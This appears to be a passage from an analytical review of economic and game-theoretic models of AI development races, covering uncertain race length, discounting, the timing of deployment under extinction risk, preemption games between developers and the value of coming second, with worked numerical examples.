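Real developers do not know how many steps remain. Han describes a version of the race in which, after every round, another round is needed with probability w. The average length is then 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.99 gives 100 rounds and w = 0.9999 gives 10,000. The expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long the race has lasted, and nobody can plan around a known last round.

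When the length of a race is uncertain, putting its average into the earlier formulas can give the wrong thresholds. With a mean of 10,000 steps, about one race in ten ends within the first 1,050, and the prize per round in those short races is very large. The average of B/W is 9.2, compared with 1 for a race of exactly 10,000 steps. If developers judge each race by its own payoff per round, the thresholds become 0.37 and 0.75, roughly those of a fixed race of 1,100 steps. If developers instead add up their winnings over many races and divide by the total number of rounds they played, only the mean length matters.

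*Falling Behind* uses a different kind of uncertain finish, which *Humans Are More Diverse* adopts for its language-model players. A race lasts at least five rounds and from then on ends with probability 0.2 after each round, for a mean of nine rounds. The developer ahead at the end wins 100. Working fast gives a developer a lead but does not bring the end closer, so a race between two unsafe developers is, on average, no shorter than one between two safe developers.

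The paper compares total payoffs. Two safe developers expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each, and two unsafe ones expect (50 + 9 × 2) × (1 − p), or 68 × (1 − p), so all-safe is better when p is above 0.132. The difference between 59 and 68 is entirely the safety cost over nine rounds, and without that cost the threshold would be zero. With the same payoffs, always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe when p is above 0.66, close to the threshold of two thirds calculated from total payoffs in the fixed race. The only other disadvantage of going slowly is the danger of being behind when the race stops.

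In all these versions, the length of the race, or its chance of stopping, is set outside the model, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They mention that discovering carelessness could lengthen the race, that talk about how close general AI is could change how developers behave, and that such an AI might require several races of different lengths, which their model treats as one. They also argue that a regulator needs to know only whether a race is short or long, not its exact length. The first table mostly supports this, since the thresholds hardly move between 100 and 1,000 steps, but it also has a wide middle range of lengths that are neither short nor long.

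Developers' beliefs about the length of the race could matter as much as its actual length. At p = 0.7, always safe is risk-dominant if developers expect the race to last 10,000 steps, but always unsafe is risk-dominant if they expect 100. Persuading developers that the race will end soon could therefore be enough to make them neglect safety, even if the technology and its dangers stay the same.

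## Discounting and impatience as the price of delay

A discount rate makes developers impatient directly, whereas averaging payoffs over the rounds of a race does so indirectly. The effect of discounting is easiest to see in a developer with no rivals, because delay then postpones its payoff without any risk of losing the race.

### How long a lone developer should wait

Suppose a developer earns nothing until it releases its system, and then collects a prize V if the release causes no disaster. If p(t) is the disaster probability for a release at time t, the developer's expected payoff is

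e^(−rt) × V × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the discount factor at the rate r and raises the probability of survival, 1 − p. The developer should keep waiting as long as the survival probability grows faster, in proportion, than the discount factor shrinks:

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > r.

The size of the prize, V, does not affect this rule, because a larger V increases the loss from a disaster and the loss from a year's delay by the same factor.

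To get a date out of the rule, suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and decays at a constant rate k, so that p(t) = p₀ × e^(−kt). The yearly fall in p is then kp, and the developer should wait as long as

p > r/(r + k).

The best wait is (1/k) × ln(p₀ × (r + k)/r), or zero if the starting risk is below the threshold. The table uses a starting risk of 30% and k = 0.5, so about 39% of the remaining risk disappears each year.

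| Discount rate r | Best wait | Risk at release | Expected payoff if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1 years | 3.8% | 88.6 |
| 5% | 2.4 years | 9.1% | 80.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 years | 16.7% | 74.1 |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 28.6% | 70.05 |

Releasing at once yields 70 at any discount rate, so at r = 20% the developer gains almost nothing by waiting the optimal length of time. Above about 21%, the developer should release at once.

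At a discount rate of 5%, the developer removes more than two thirds of the risk even if no rule or promise from a rival leads it to do so. But the remaining 9% risk is optimal only for the developer. If a disaster also caused outsiders a loss of h times the prize, and the developer took that loss into account, the threshold would be r/(r + k) divided by 1 + h. With h = 10 and r = 5%, the developer would wait 7.2 years rather than 2.4 and release at a risk of 0.8%.

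Any risk of losing the prize during the wait adds to the discount rate r. If a rival has a steady 10% chance per year of getting there first and taking everything, a developer with a discount rate of 5% should act as if its rate were 15%, and wait six months.

### The discount rate implied by averaging

The same arithmetic shows how much impatience Han and colleagues' round-based model assumes. Let T be the number of years that a race between two safe developers takes. Two unsafe developers finish after T/s years, which is T × (1 − 1/s) years sooner. Averaging per round makes the earlier prize worth s times as much, while a discount rate would make it worth e^(rT(1 − 1/s)) times as much. The two agree when

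r = ln(s) / (T × (1 − 1/s)).

With s = 1.5, this discount rate is about 1.22/T, or 12% a year for a ten-year race and 61% for a two-year race. Averaging therefore implies the most impatience where the calendar delay is shortest. In the two-year race, being careful adds only eight months, but in the model that delay still reduces the value of the prize by a third.

If developers instead discount total payoffs at an ordinary rate, and market revenue is small enough to ignore, all-safe is better when p > 1 − e^(−rT(1 − 1/s)), and always safe spreads when p > 1 − (1/3) × e^(−rT(1 − 1/s)). At a discount rate of 10%, these thresholds are:

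| Length of the safe race | Discount rate implied by averaging | All-safe pays better above p = | Always safe spreads above p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 61% | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 5 years | 24% | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 10 years | 12% | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 20 years | 6% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Averaging gives 0.33 and 0.78 in every row. For races of a few years, it therefore greatly overstates the range of risks at which developers are better off being careless. Averaging affects which strategy spreads much less.

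### When the discount rate cancels out

The lone developer earns nothing while it waits, so delay costs it interest on the whole prize. A company that already sells AI services keeps its current profits if it stops advancing, and gives up only the growth.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping also ends the danger, Fudenberg and Koh show that such a firm should compare the growth rate of its profits with the hazard rate. Suppose it earns 100 a year, its profits grow by 30% a year as long as it keeps developing, and the hazard is 10% a year. At r = 5%, stopping now secures a stream of profits worth 100/0.05 = 2,000. Another month of development adds 2.5% to that stream, or 50, but carries a 0.83% risk of losing the whole stream, an expected loss of about 17. At r = 20%, the stream is worth 500, the gain is 12.5 and the expected loss is 4.2. The gain is three times the expected loss in both cases,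 so a patient firm and an impatient one make the same choice.

The calculation treats the rival's technology as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh use it to find the furthest point to which two firms would push the technology if each could immediately see when the other stopped. A similar comparison for a monopolist gives the nearest point. Neither limit depends on r.

The discount rate also cancels in a well-known model of the choice facing society as a whole. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), first circulated as a working paper in 2023, the economist Charles Jones asks how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. In the simpler of his two models, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Discounting scales the value of the gain and the value of the lives at stake by the same factor.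 Society should therefore run the AI as long as

growth rate > extinction risk per year × value of a year of life,

where the last term is measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since people's willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

With a risk of 2% a year, the loss is 12% and the gain 10%, so the AI should not run at all. With a risk of 1%, it should run for a while, and how long depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (logarithmic utility), the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If the value falls somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2), the best choice is 4.5 years,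 with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, but his results show that attitudes to risk and wealth can greatly change the best choice even in a model where impatience has no effect.

For someone who values every extra dollar equally, the value of a year of life in Jones's rule is 1, and the rule becomes the same as the one for Fudenberg and Koh's firm, which continues while growth exceeds the hazard. A firm that only maximizes profit would thus accept up to 10% risk a year for 10% growth, while Jones's average American would accept up to 1.7%. The firm and the public could have the same discount rate and still differ by a factor of six in the risk at which they would stop.

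### Why patience can help or hurt

A developer with a low discount rate loses less by waiting and gives more weight to what a rival might do in later years. Suppose that carelessness brings a developer a one-time gain of 10, but its rival then retaliates and the developer loses 1 a year forever. The present value of those losses is 20 at a discount rate of 5%, which outweighs the gain, but only 5 at a rate of 20%. In this example, the developer stays careful if its discount rate is below 10%.

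Now suppose that carelessness costs 10 once, say as a fine, and wins a market position worth an extra 1 a year for ever. That position is worth 20 to a developer with r = 5% and 5 to one with r = 20%. The threshold is again r = 10%, but this time the patient developer is the careless one. If the winner's advantage and the rival's retaliation both last for ever, r cancels out and only their sizes matter.

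Whether patience makes AI developers safer therefore depends largely on how long a lead lasts compared with how long rivals can respond to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower discount rate favours slowing down together when a follower can catch up and respond for as long as the industry survives. In a contest for lasting dominance, the loser may have no way to retaliate afterwards. Patience would not have made the conditionally safe strategy succeed in the short round-based race either, because its retaliation ends when the race does.

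### Whose impatience counts

The models so far use the discount rate of a company or of society in general. Governments, people alive today and future generations have different reasons to hurry, and the waiting rule gives a different result for each.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), delay is dangerous because humanity might go extinct from another cause, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) could have prevented. The rule for when to deploy is the same as the lone developer's, except that the background rate of extinction replaces the financial discount rate r. If the risk of deploying the AI falls by 10% a year and the background rate is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the deployment risk falls to about 1%.

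Binder's more troubling point is that a government will usually count threats to its own survival, which are larger than threats to humanity. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed would deploy at a risk of about 9%. Better safety techniques can then backfire. Suppose the risk is 12% and the government would wait about three years for it to fall to 9%. If a newly published technique cuts the risk to 5%, the government deploys at once and at a lower risk. But if the technique cuts it only to 8.9%, the government deploys at once at nearly the 9% it would have accepted anyway, and others lose any chance of persuading it to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

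*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

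During each year of waiting, some people die and lose their chance of the longer life. The average mortality rate, 1/40 or 2.5% a year, therefore adds to the discount rate. When the benefits of a successful launch are very large, Bostrom's threshold is the same as the lone developer's, except that r is replaced by r plus the mortality rate. In the earlier example with r = 2%, this shortens the best wait from 4.1 years to 2.6.

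When the benefits are smaller, discounting can have the opposite effect. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait, no discounting | At r = 3% | At r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

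If a launch only makes life longer, its benefits lie decades or centuries away. An impatient person cares much less about them than about being killed now, so discounting delays the launch. If life also gets much better straight away, an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. With these numbers, discounting starts to bring the launch forward once life afterwards is about 23% better. A discount rate of 3% also lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44% if the quality of life stays the same.

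People alive today would also prefer different delays. Under the same assumptions, with no discounting and no improvement in quality of life, someone with an average of 10 years left would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then possibly pausing before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, with a discount rate of 3% and a risk of 50% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and does not present the calculations as a policy recommendation.

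Much of the criticism concerns what the calculation leaves out. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting people's own life-years misses what ordinary people also want, which is for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Another commenter argued that the ethical starting point determines the answer before any modelling. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he doesn't endorse as the whole truth, and that concern for one's parents weighs against concern for one's children. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the paper states its limits but fears that policymakers will ignore them. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

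The critics are right that the most striking figures depend on the moral view, but those figures also depend on the medical forecast. If superintelligence added 20 years to life rather than 1,360, the now-or-never threshold would be 33%, even if only people alive today counted. The reply about parents is weaker than it looks. Caring for parents and caring for children may cancel out in deciding when living people would want a launch, but neither accounts for the value of later generations existing.

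Bostrom himself took the opposite perspective in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which counts everyone who might ever live. He concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. If civilization could last a billion years and every year counts equally, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the future, so that is roughly the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the longest delay worth accepting for the same reduction is about one year. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies Bostrom's essay as the main intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from other policy questions, and rejects its argument.

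*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that with any positive discount rate, early gains from growth may outweigh later extinction, even if that extinction is certain. At a discount rate of 2%, welfare more than 100 years from now makes up only 13.5% of the present value of a constant stream. A technology that raised welfare by 16% but was certain to kill everyone in a century would therefore pass a cost-benefit test. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, says that the US and British governments use rates of roughly 2% to 4%, while people who give great weight to the far future may use less than 1%.

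But a low discount rate does not always call for more caution. Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction at launch, after which consumption becomes infinite. In this version, risk aversion is again 2, so extra consumption loses value quickly and even infinite consumption brings only a limited gain. Jones counts future people, so he subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept.

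| Discount rate minus birth rate | AI leaves mortality at 1% a year | AI halves mortality to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Greater patience lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because more of the future is at stake. But if AI also makes people live longer, greater patience raises the acceptable risk, because every later generation gets the longer lives as well.

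The 91.2% figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. Mortality adds to the rate at which future welfare loses weight, so in the bottom row that rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes a constant stream of welfare eleven times as valuable with AI. A slightly higher discount rate would shrink that ratio considerably. The figure also relies on a constant birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. As a check, Jones considers a model in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. The highest acceptable risk in that model is 50% with no discounting. He acknowledges that both models leave out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk.

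## First-mover advantage and the pressure to release early

Economists use preemption games to study how a rival adds to a developer's own impatience. In these timing games, each player would like to wait but gains by moving just before its rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) set out the standard two-firm version in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, building on an earlier model in which firms commit to their adoption dates in advance.

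### When firms commit to their dates

Jennifer Reinganum published that model in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). Two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time, and the first to adopt it takes profits from the other. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset. Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that in equilibrium the firms adopt at different dates, although they are identical, and that the earlier one earns more.

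*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) illustrates the two-firm game with numbers that also work for Reinganum's version. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 440 a year while it is the only adopter, and 300 a year once both have adopted. The discount rate is 10%. The cost of adopting starts at 20,000 and falls at a continuous rate of 24% a year.

Delay therefore saves a firm 34% of the cost per year, 24% from the falling price and 10% in interest. The firm should adopt once that saving drops to the yearly profit it gives up by waiting. The firm that goes first gives up 440 a year, so it adopts after 11.4 years, when the cost is about 1,290. The other gives up 300 a year, so it adopts after 13.0 years, when the cost is about 880. The leader's gain, valued at the start of the race, is 611, and the follower's is 577.

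Neither firm can do better by changing its date alone. If the follower adopted just before year 11.4, its rival would still adopt on schedule, so the follower would have the market to itself for only an instant and its payoff would fall to about 545.

### Why the schedule unravels

Fudenberg and Tirole let each firm watch the other and change its plans. The follower then gains by moving just before year 11.4. Its rival sees this and does best to wait until year 13.0, so the firm that moved first has the market to itself for 1.6 years and earns almost 611 instead of 577. But the rival can work this out too, and would move slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every planned date at which leading earns more than following, so the first move gets earlier until leading has no advantage.

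The follower's payoff is 577 for any first adoption up to year 13.0, because its best date does not depend on when the leader moved. The leader's payoff starts far below that, because early adoption is so expensive. It reaches 577 at year 10.1, peaks at 611 at year 11.4, and falls back to 577 at year 13.0. Both firms would rather follow before year 10.1 and lead just after it, so the first firm adopts at year 10.1, at a cost of about 1,770. Each firm then gets 577 in either role, so the leader loses its entire advantage by adopting early.

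A plan to adopt together in year 13.0 would fail for the same reason, since either firm could earn 611 by adopting alone in year 11.4. Joint adoption is still possible if firms already earn profits from an older technology. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait until the late date that is best for them jointly. A firm that adopted earlier would pay a high price for a lead that lasted only until the other followed. Among AI companies, such waiting is most plausible where existing products sell well and rivals can quickly match a new release.

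### Release dates for an AI system

Qi applies the preemption game to AI. Waiting makes the system better rather than cheaper, and the first-mover share m is permanent. Quality after t periods of development is 1 − e^(−t), so each period removes about 63% of the remaining shortfall. With a discount rate of 0.1 per period, a firm's payoff is

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × market share.

A lone firm should wait while quality grows by more than 10% a period. The growth rate is 1/(e^t − 1), which falls to 0.1 when e^t = 11, or t = 2.40. Quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715 after discounting.

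With two firms, the follower has nothing more to fear once the leader has released. It therefore also waits until 2.40, and gets (1 − m) × 0.715. Leading and following pay the same at the date t that solves

m × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = (1 − m) × 0.715.

At m = 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.215. A firm that led at t = 1 would get 0.400, so its rival would want to lead earlier. A firm that led at t = 0.2 would get only 0.124 and would rather follow. The two sides are equal at t = 0.38.

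| First-mover share m | First release | Quality at first release | Payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.350 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.322 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.072 |

If both firms could bind themselves to release at 2.40, each would get 0.358, more than in any row of the table.

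A small first-mover advantage can cut the wait before release by more than half. At m = 0.55, the first release comes at 1.05 rather than 2.40, and even a 51% share brings it forward to 1.67. The effect is large because a lone firm's payoff is nearly flat around its best date. Releasing at 1.67 instead of 2.40 reduces the value of the market by only 4%, so a slight reward for being first can outweigh the loss from releasing much earlier.

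Making firms more patient delays release only a little in this race. As the discount rate approaches zero, a lone firm would wait almost forever to perfect its system, but with two firms and m = 0.7, the first release would still come at time 0.56, with a quality of only 0.43.

These dates depend heavily on the assumption that the leader keeps its share whatever happens next. At m = 0.7, the leader releases a system of quality 0.32 and still holds 70% of the market after its rival releases one of quality 0.91. Preemption shortens the wait by 84% in Qi's example, but by 11% in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's, where the leader's advantage ends when the follower adopts. The pressure to release early may therefore be much weaker where customers switch easily to a better system.

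### Whether the second firm rushes too

Qi has both firms release at the early date. But at m = 0.7, two firms that released together at 0.38 would split the market and get 0.153 each, while either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. In Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption equilibrium, only one firm moves early and the other waits. The same happens in Qi's own extension to firms of unequal speed, where the slower firm releases at the date it would choose if it were alone.

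Qi measures the harm from a release as (1 − quality)². At m = 0.7, the harm is 0.46 for the early release and 0.01 for one at 2.40. If both firms released early, the total harm would be about twice as high as when the follower waits.

It also changes the model's prediction. Qi cites the frontier models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between 12 and 24 November 2025 as confirmation that rivals release together. But a two-firm race in which the follower waits should produce releases about two periods apart at m = 0.7. The November cluster isn't good evidence for Qi's two-firm version, though it doesn't rule out preemption, because races with three or more firms can produce clusters.

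Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Hoppe reports that a study of American newspapers in the 1960s found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its only rival had left the market, as theories of preemption would predict. A study of British machine tools found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected its timing.

### A disaster that hits both firms

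Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of releasing an unsafe system does not restrain either firm if a disaster would hurt both equally. The expected loss then lowers the leader's payoff and the follower's by the same amount, so it cancels out when a firm compares the two.

Suppose that in Qi's example with m = 0.7, the first release lowers each firm's expected payoff by 0.3, regardless of which firm releases first or when. The payoff curves still cross at 0.38, but each firm now ends up with 0.215 − 0.3 = −0.085. Both would be better off if neither ever released, but that outcome is unstable because a firm that expected its rival never to release could release at 2.40 and earn 0.50 − 0.3 = 0.20. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it grows with the size of the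 disaster.

Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no deterrent effect, but the example supports this only for expected losses up to 0.50. Above that, a firm whose rival will never release cannot gain by releasing at any date, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Racing remains an equilibrium too, because a firm that expects its rival to release faces the disaster whether or not it releases. Tan's argument concerns a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. If they could change that expectation, the prospect of a large enough disaster might deter them.

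### More rivals

Qi finds that additional rivals make the first release earlier. The first firm to release still gets the share m, and the others divide the rest equally. At m = 0.6, the first release comes at 0.72 with two firms, 0.28 with three and 0.18 with four.

In those figures, the leader always gets 60%, while each follower's share falls from 40% with two firms to 20% with three and 13% with four. The gain from being first rather than following therefore grows with each added rival. If the leader instead always got 1.5 times as much as each follower, as it does with two firms, the first release would stay at 0.72 however many firms took part.

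Qi's followers also have no reason to race each other, since they all get the same share. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that a race for second place can weaken the race for first. Suppose a third firm joins their earlier example, and each firm earns 150 a year once all three have adopted. Coming second is now much better than coming third, so competition for second place moves the second adoption from year 13.0 to year 11.0. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt even earlier, at a higher cost that the extra profit would not cover. The first two firms therefore adopt together in year 11.0, almost a year later than the first adoption in the two-firm race.

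If two adopters earn 240 a year each rather than 300, the first two adoptions come separately, in years 10.5 and 12.4. The first is still later than it would be with only two firms, when it would come in year 9.6. By contrast, Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that firms that commit to their dates in advance adopt in sequence, even if there are infinitely many of them.

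Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006), in *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, added uncertain demand and found that when firms invest one after another, adding firms alternately delays and hastens the first investment. It comes later with three firms than with two. In their numerical example, it comes earlier with four firms than with three, but still later than with two, and the differences become very small as more firms join. If the first two of three firms invest together, they may do so earlier than the leader in a two-firm race. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, found that in a market where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, adding competitors beyond two does not bring the first entry forward.

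The number of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure there is to make the first release early. A new entrant adds to that pressure if it mainly reduces what a follower can earn, but may ease it if it starts a race for second place.

### Secret progress

In the games above, firms know how good their rival's technology is at every date. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, analyse two firms whose research advances in random steps, with each firm seeing only its own progress. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the one that patents first does better. All a firm knows about its rival is that it has not patented yet.

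In equilibrium, each firm patents once its progress exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls over time because the longer the race lasts, the more progress the rival has probably made, and the more likely the rival is to patent after one further step.

Secrecy makes the race longer on average. When progress is public, a firm that sees its rival close to patenting becomes willing to patent sooner, which makes the rival willing to patent sooner too. Both firms' standards immediately fall to a level that secretive firms approach only gradually. Secretive firms still stop earlier than they would if they decided jointly, at least when each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress.

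Qi's example can show why uncertainty about a rival's timing helps. A firm that knows exactly when its rival will release can win the larger share by moving an instant earlier. If the rival might instead release at any moment, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per period, moving an instant earlier avoids only the risk of the rival releasing in that instant. At m = 0.7, a firm facing that hazard does best to wait until 1.33 rather than 0.38. This calculation takes the rival's behaviour as given, so it is not an equilibrium. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, find that secrecy also tends to reduce the losses from preemption when firms do not know whether a rival has entered the race. In their model, competition both intensifies and eases over time.

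More openness about progress could therefore make AI companies release sooner. *Racing to Ruin* models a different kind of openness, in which firms see when a rival stops developing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in this model, stopping just before a rival gives almost the same payoff as stopping just after it, so firms don't rush to move first. A company that could prove it had paused, without revealing how close it was to a release, might get the benefit of being observed without alarming its rivals.

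## What second place is worth and what arriving late costs

A developer that takes extra time for safety does not always lose first place by it, because it might have come second anyway, or might still win. Apart from interest, the cost of being late is

(added chance of coming second) × (reward for first place − reward for second place).

Suppose first place is worth 75 and second place 25. If care lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, its expected reward falls by 5. If care makes the rival certain to win, its expected reward falls by 25. The loss is the drop in the chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two rewards. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses this product to model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence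 (AGI), which it defines as AI that can stand in for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The formula is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A and B are the rewards for first and second place and x is the chance that a careful country still beats one that accelerates.

### Speed and luck

In Han and colleagues' round-based race, x is zero because a slower developer always loses. Suppose instead that a single breakthrough ends the race, that it could come at any moment, and that an unsafe developer is s times as likely as a safe one to make it in any given month. Whenever the breakthrough comes, the odds are s to 1 that the unsafe developer made it, so the safe one wins with probability 1/(1 + s), or 40% when s = 1.5.

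Luck matters less when a developer needs several breakthroughs, because good and bad luck tend to even out. At s = 1.5, the safe developer's chances are:

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance that the safe developer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

A race of 100 random steps is thus almost the same as one in which speed alone decides.

The difference has a large effect on which strategy spreads. If developers compare total winnings and market revenue is negligible, always safe is risk-dominant in the one-breakthrough race when

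1/2 + 1/(1 + s) > (1 − p) × (1/2 + s/(1 + s)),

or p > 1 − (s + 3)/(3s + 1). At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.18, compared with 0.67 when the faster developer always wins. If unsafe development is only 1% faster, the threshold falls to 0.005, while in the deterministic race it stays at 0.67. The severe penalty for a tiny delay in the round-based model therefore comes from leaving out luck.

Gan covers the range between a lottery and a certain win for the first company to arrive. In his baseline, each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so in his three-company race, a company that falls one month behind two level rivals loses about 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning. If each company keeps a business worth 100 when there is no disaster, and the winner gets another 300, that loss costs the company 5, or 2.5% of the 200 it could expect. Interest for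 the month costs only 0.5.

If a head start matters half as much, or if the prize is half as large a share of the industry's value, the companies cut capability research from 50% of their computing to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Either change has the same effect because the companies' decision depends only on the product of the two factors.

### What the runner-up gets

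In the next table, winning is worth 100 and the rival is careless. Being careful lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 40% if luck decides the race, and from 50% to zero if speed decides it.

| What second place brings | Value of second place | Cost of care if luck decides | Cost of care if speed decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| A share of the market | 40 | 6 | 30 |
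| A cheap copy of the leader's work | 110 | −1 | −5 |
| Harm from a hostile winner | −100 | 20 | 100 |

The follower can make more profit than the leader because it saves on development. For example, the leader might sell 160 worth of services after spending 60 on research, for a profit of 100, while the follower sells 140 after spending 30 on copying, for a profit of 110. Each developer would then gain by taking the time to be careful and letting the other go first. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage as a possibility their model leaves out. In their formula, it would make A − B negative, so a country would do better to be careful whatever its rival did.

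Gan considers an extreme form of copying, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that all of them face in full. The companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, which stretches the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. By contrast, revealing only how far a company has got, without the findings themselves, can hasten a race. Gan notes that publication would in practice be delayed, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

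A hostile winner has the opposite effect. Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster costs 900, and a country can win only by rushing. If its rival's system would certainly be safe, the country should rush as long as the risk is below

(100 + harm from losing) / (100 + 900).

Under the formula, the highest risk of disaster the country should accept is 10% if losing does no harm, 20% if the harm is 100, and 50% if it is 400. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The formula easily gives risks that high, but it assumes that the country fully trusts its rival's engineering. If the rival's system is just as dangerous, holding back offers no protection, and the country should rush at any risk short of certain disaster.

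### Tan's argument about a shared disaster

Tan's claim that a shared disaster does not deter racing, first posted in December 2025, rests on that last case. In the full model, two states are waiting to deploy an AGI whose value V changes over time. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability 1 − p the system is safe, and the leader gets the share m of its value while the follower gets the rest. With probability p there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

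leader: (1 − p) × m × V − p × D − I

follower: (1 − p) × (1 − m) × V − p × D.

Each state tries to deploy first as soon as leading pays more than following. The p × D terms cancel, leaving

V > I / ((2m − 1) × (1 − p)).

The players' discount rates play no part in this condition either. Tan compares the result with two other thresholds. One is the value at which the leader's own payoff becomes positive, and the other is the value at which deployment benefits the two states together, whose combined loss is 2D. With I = 10, p = 20% and a winner that takes everything (m = 1), the thresholds are:

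| Loss to each side, D | States race to deploy above V = | Leader expects a gain above V = | Both together gain above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

When D = 100 and V = 20, a state that deploys expects to lose 14, but one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20. Each therefore tries to go first. Values between the second and third columns make up the suicide region, which exists at any positive D when the winner takes everything. When m is lower, the region exists only if p × D exceeds I × (1 − m)/(2m − 1). (Tan's proof prints a different condition, which does not follow from the thresholds.)

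Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where waiting offers a state protection that it doesn't offer in the AGI race. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so the harm from war lowers the payoff from striking but not from waiting. A larger D therefore makes the state more cautious.

Safety research can even bring deployment forward in this model, because a safer system is worth more to the leader. Tan assumes that the risk p falls exponentially with research time. As p falls from 50% to 20%, the value at which the states start racing falls from 20 to 12.5.

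### When the losses do not cancel

The cancellation holds only if both sides lose the same amount, the risk is the same whoever leads, and a state that waits can expect its rival to deploy almost at once.

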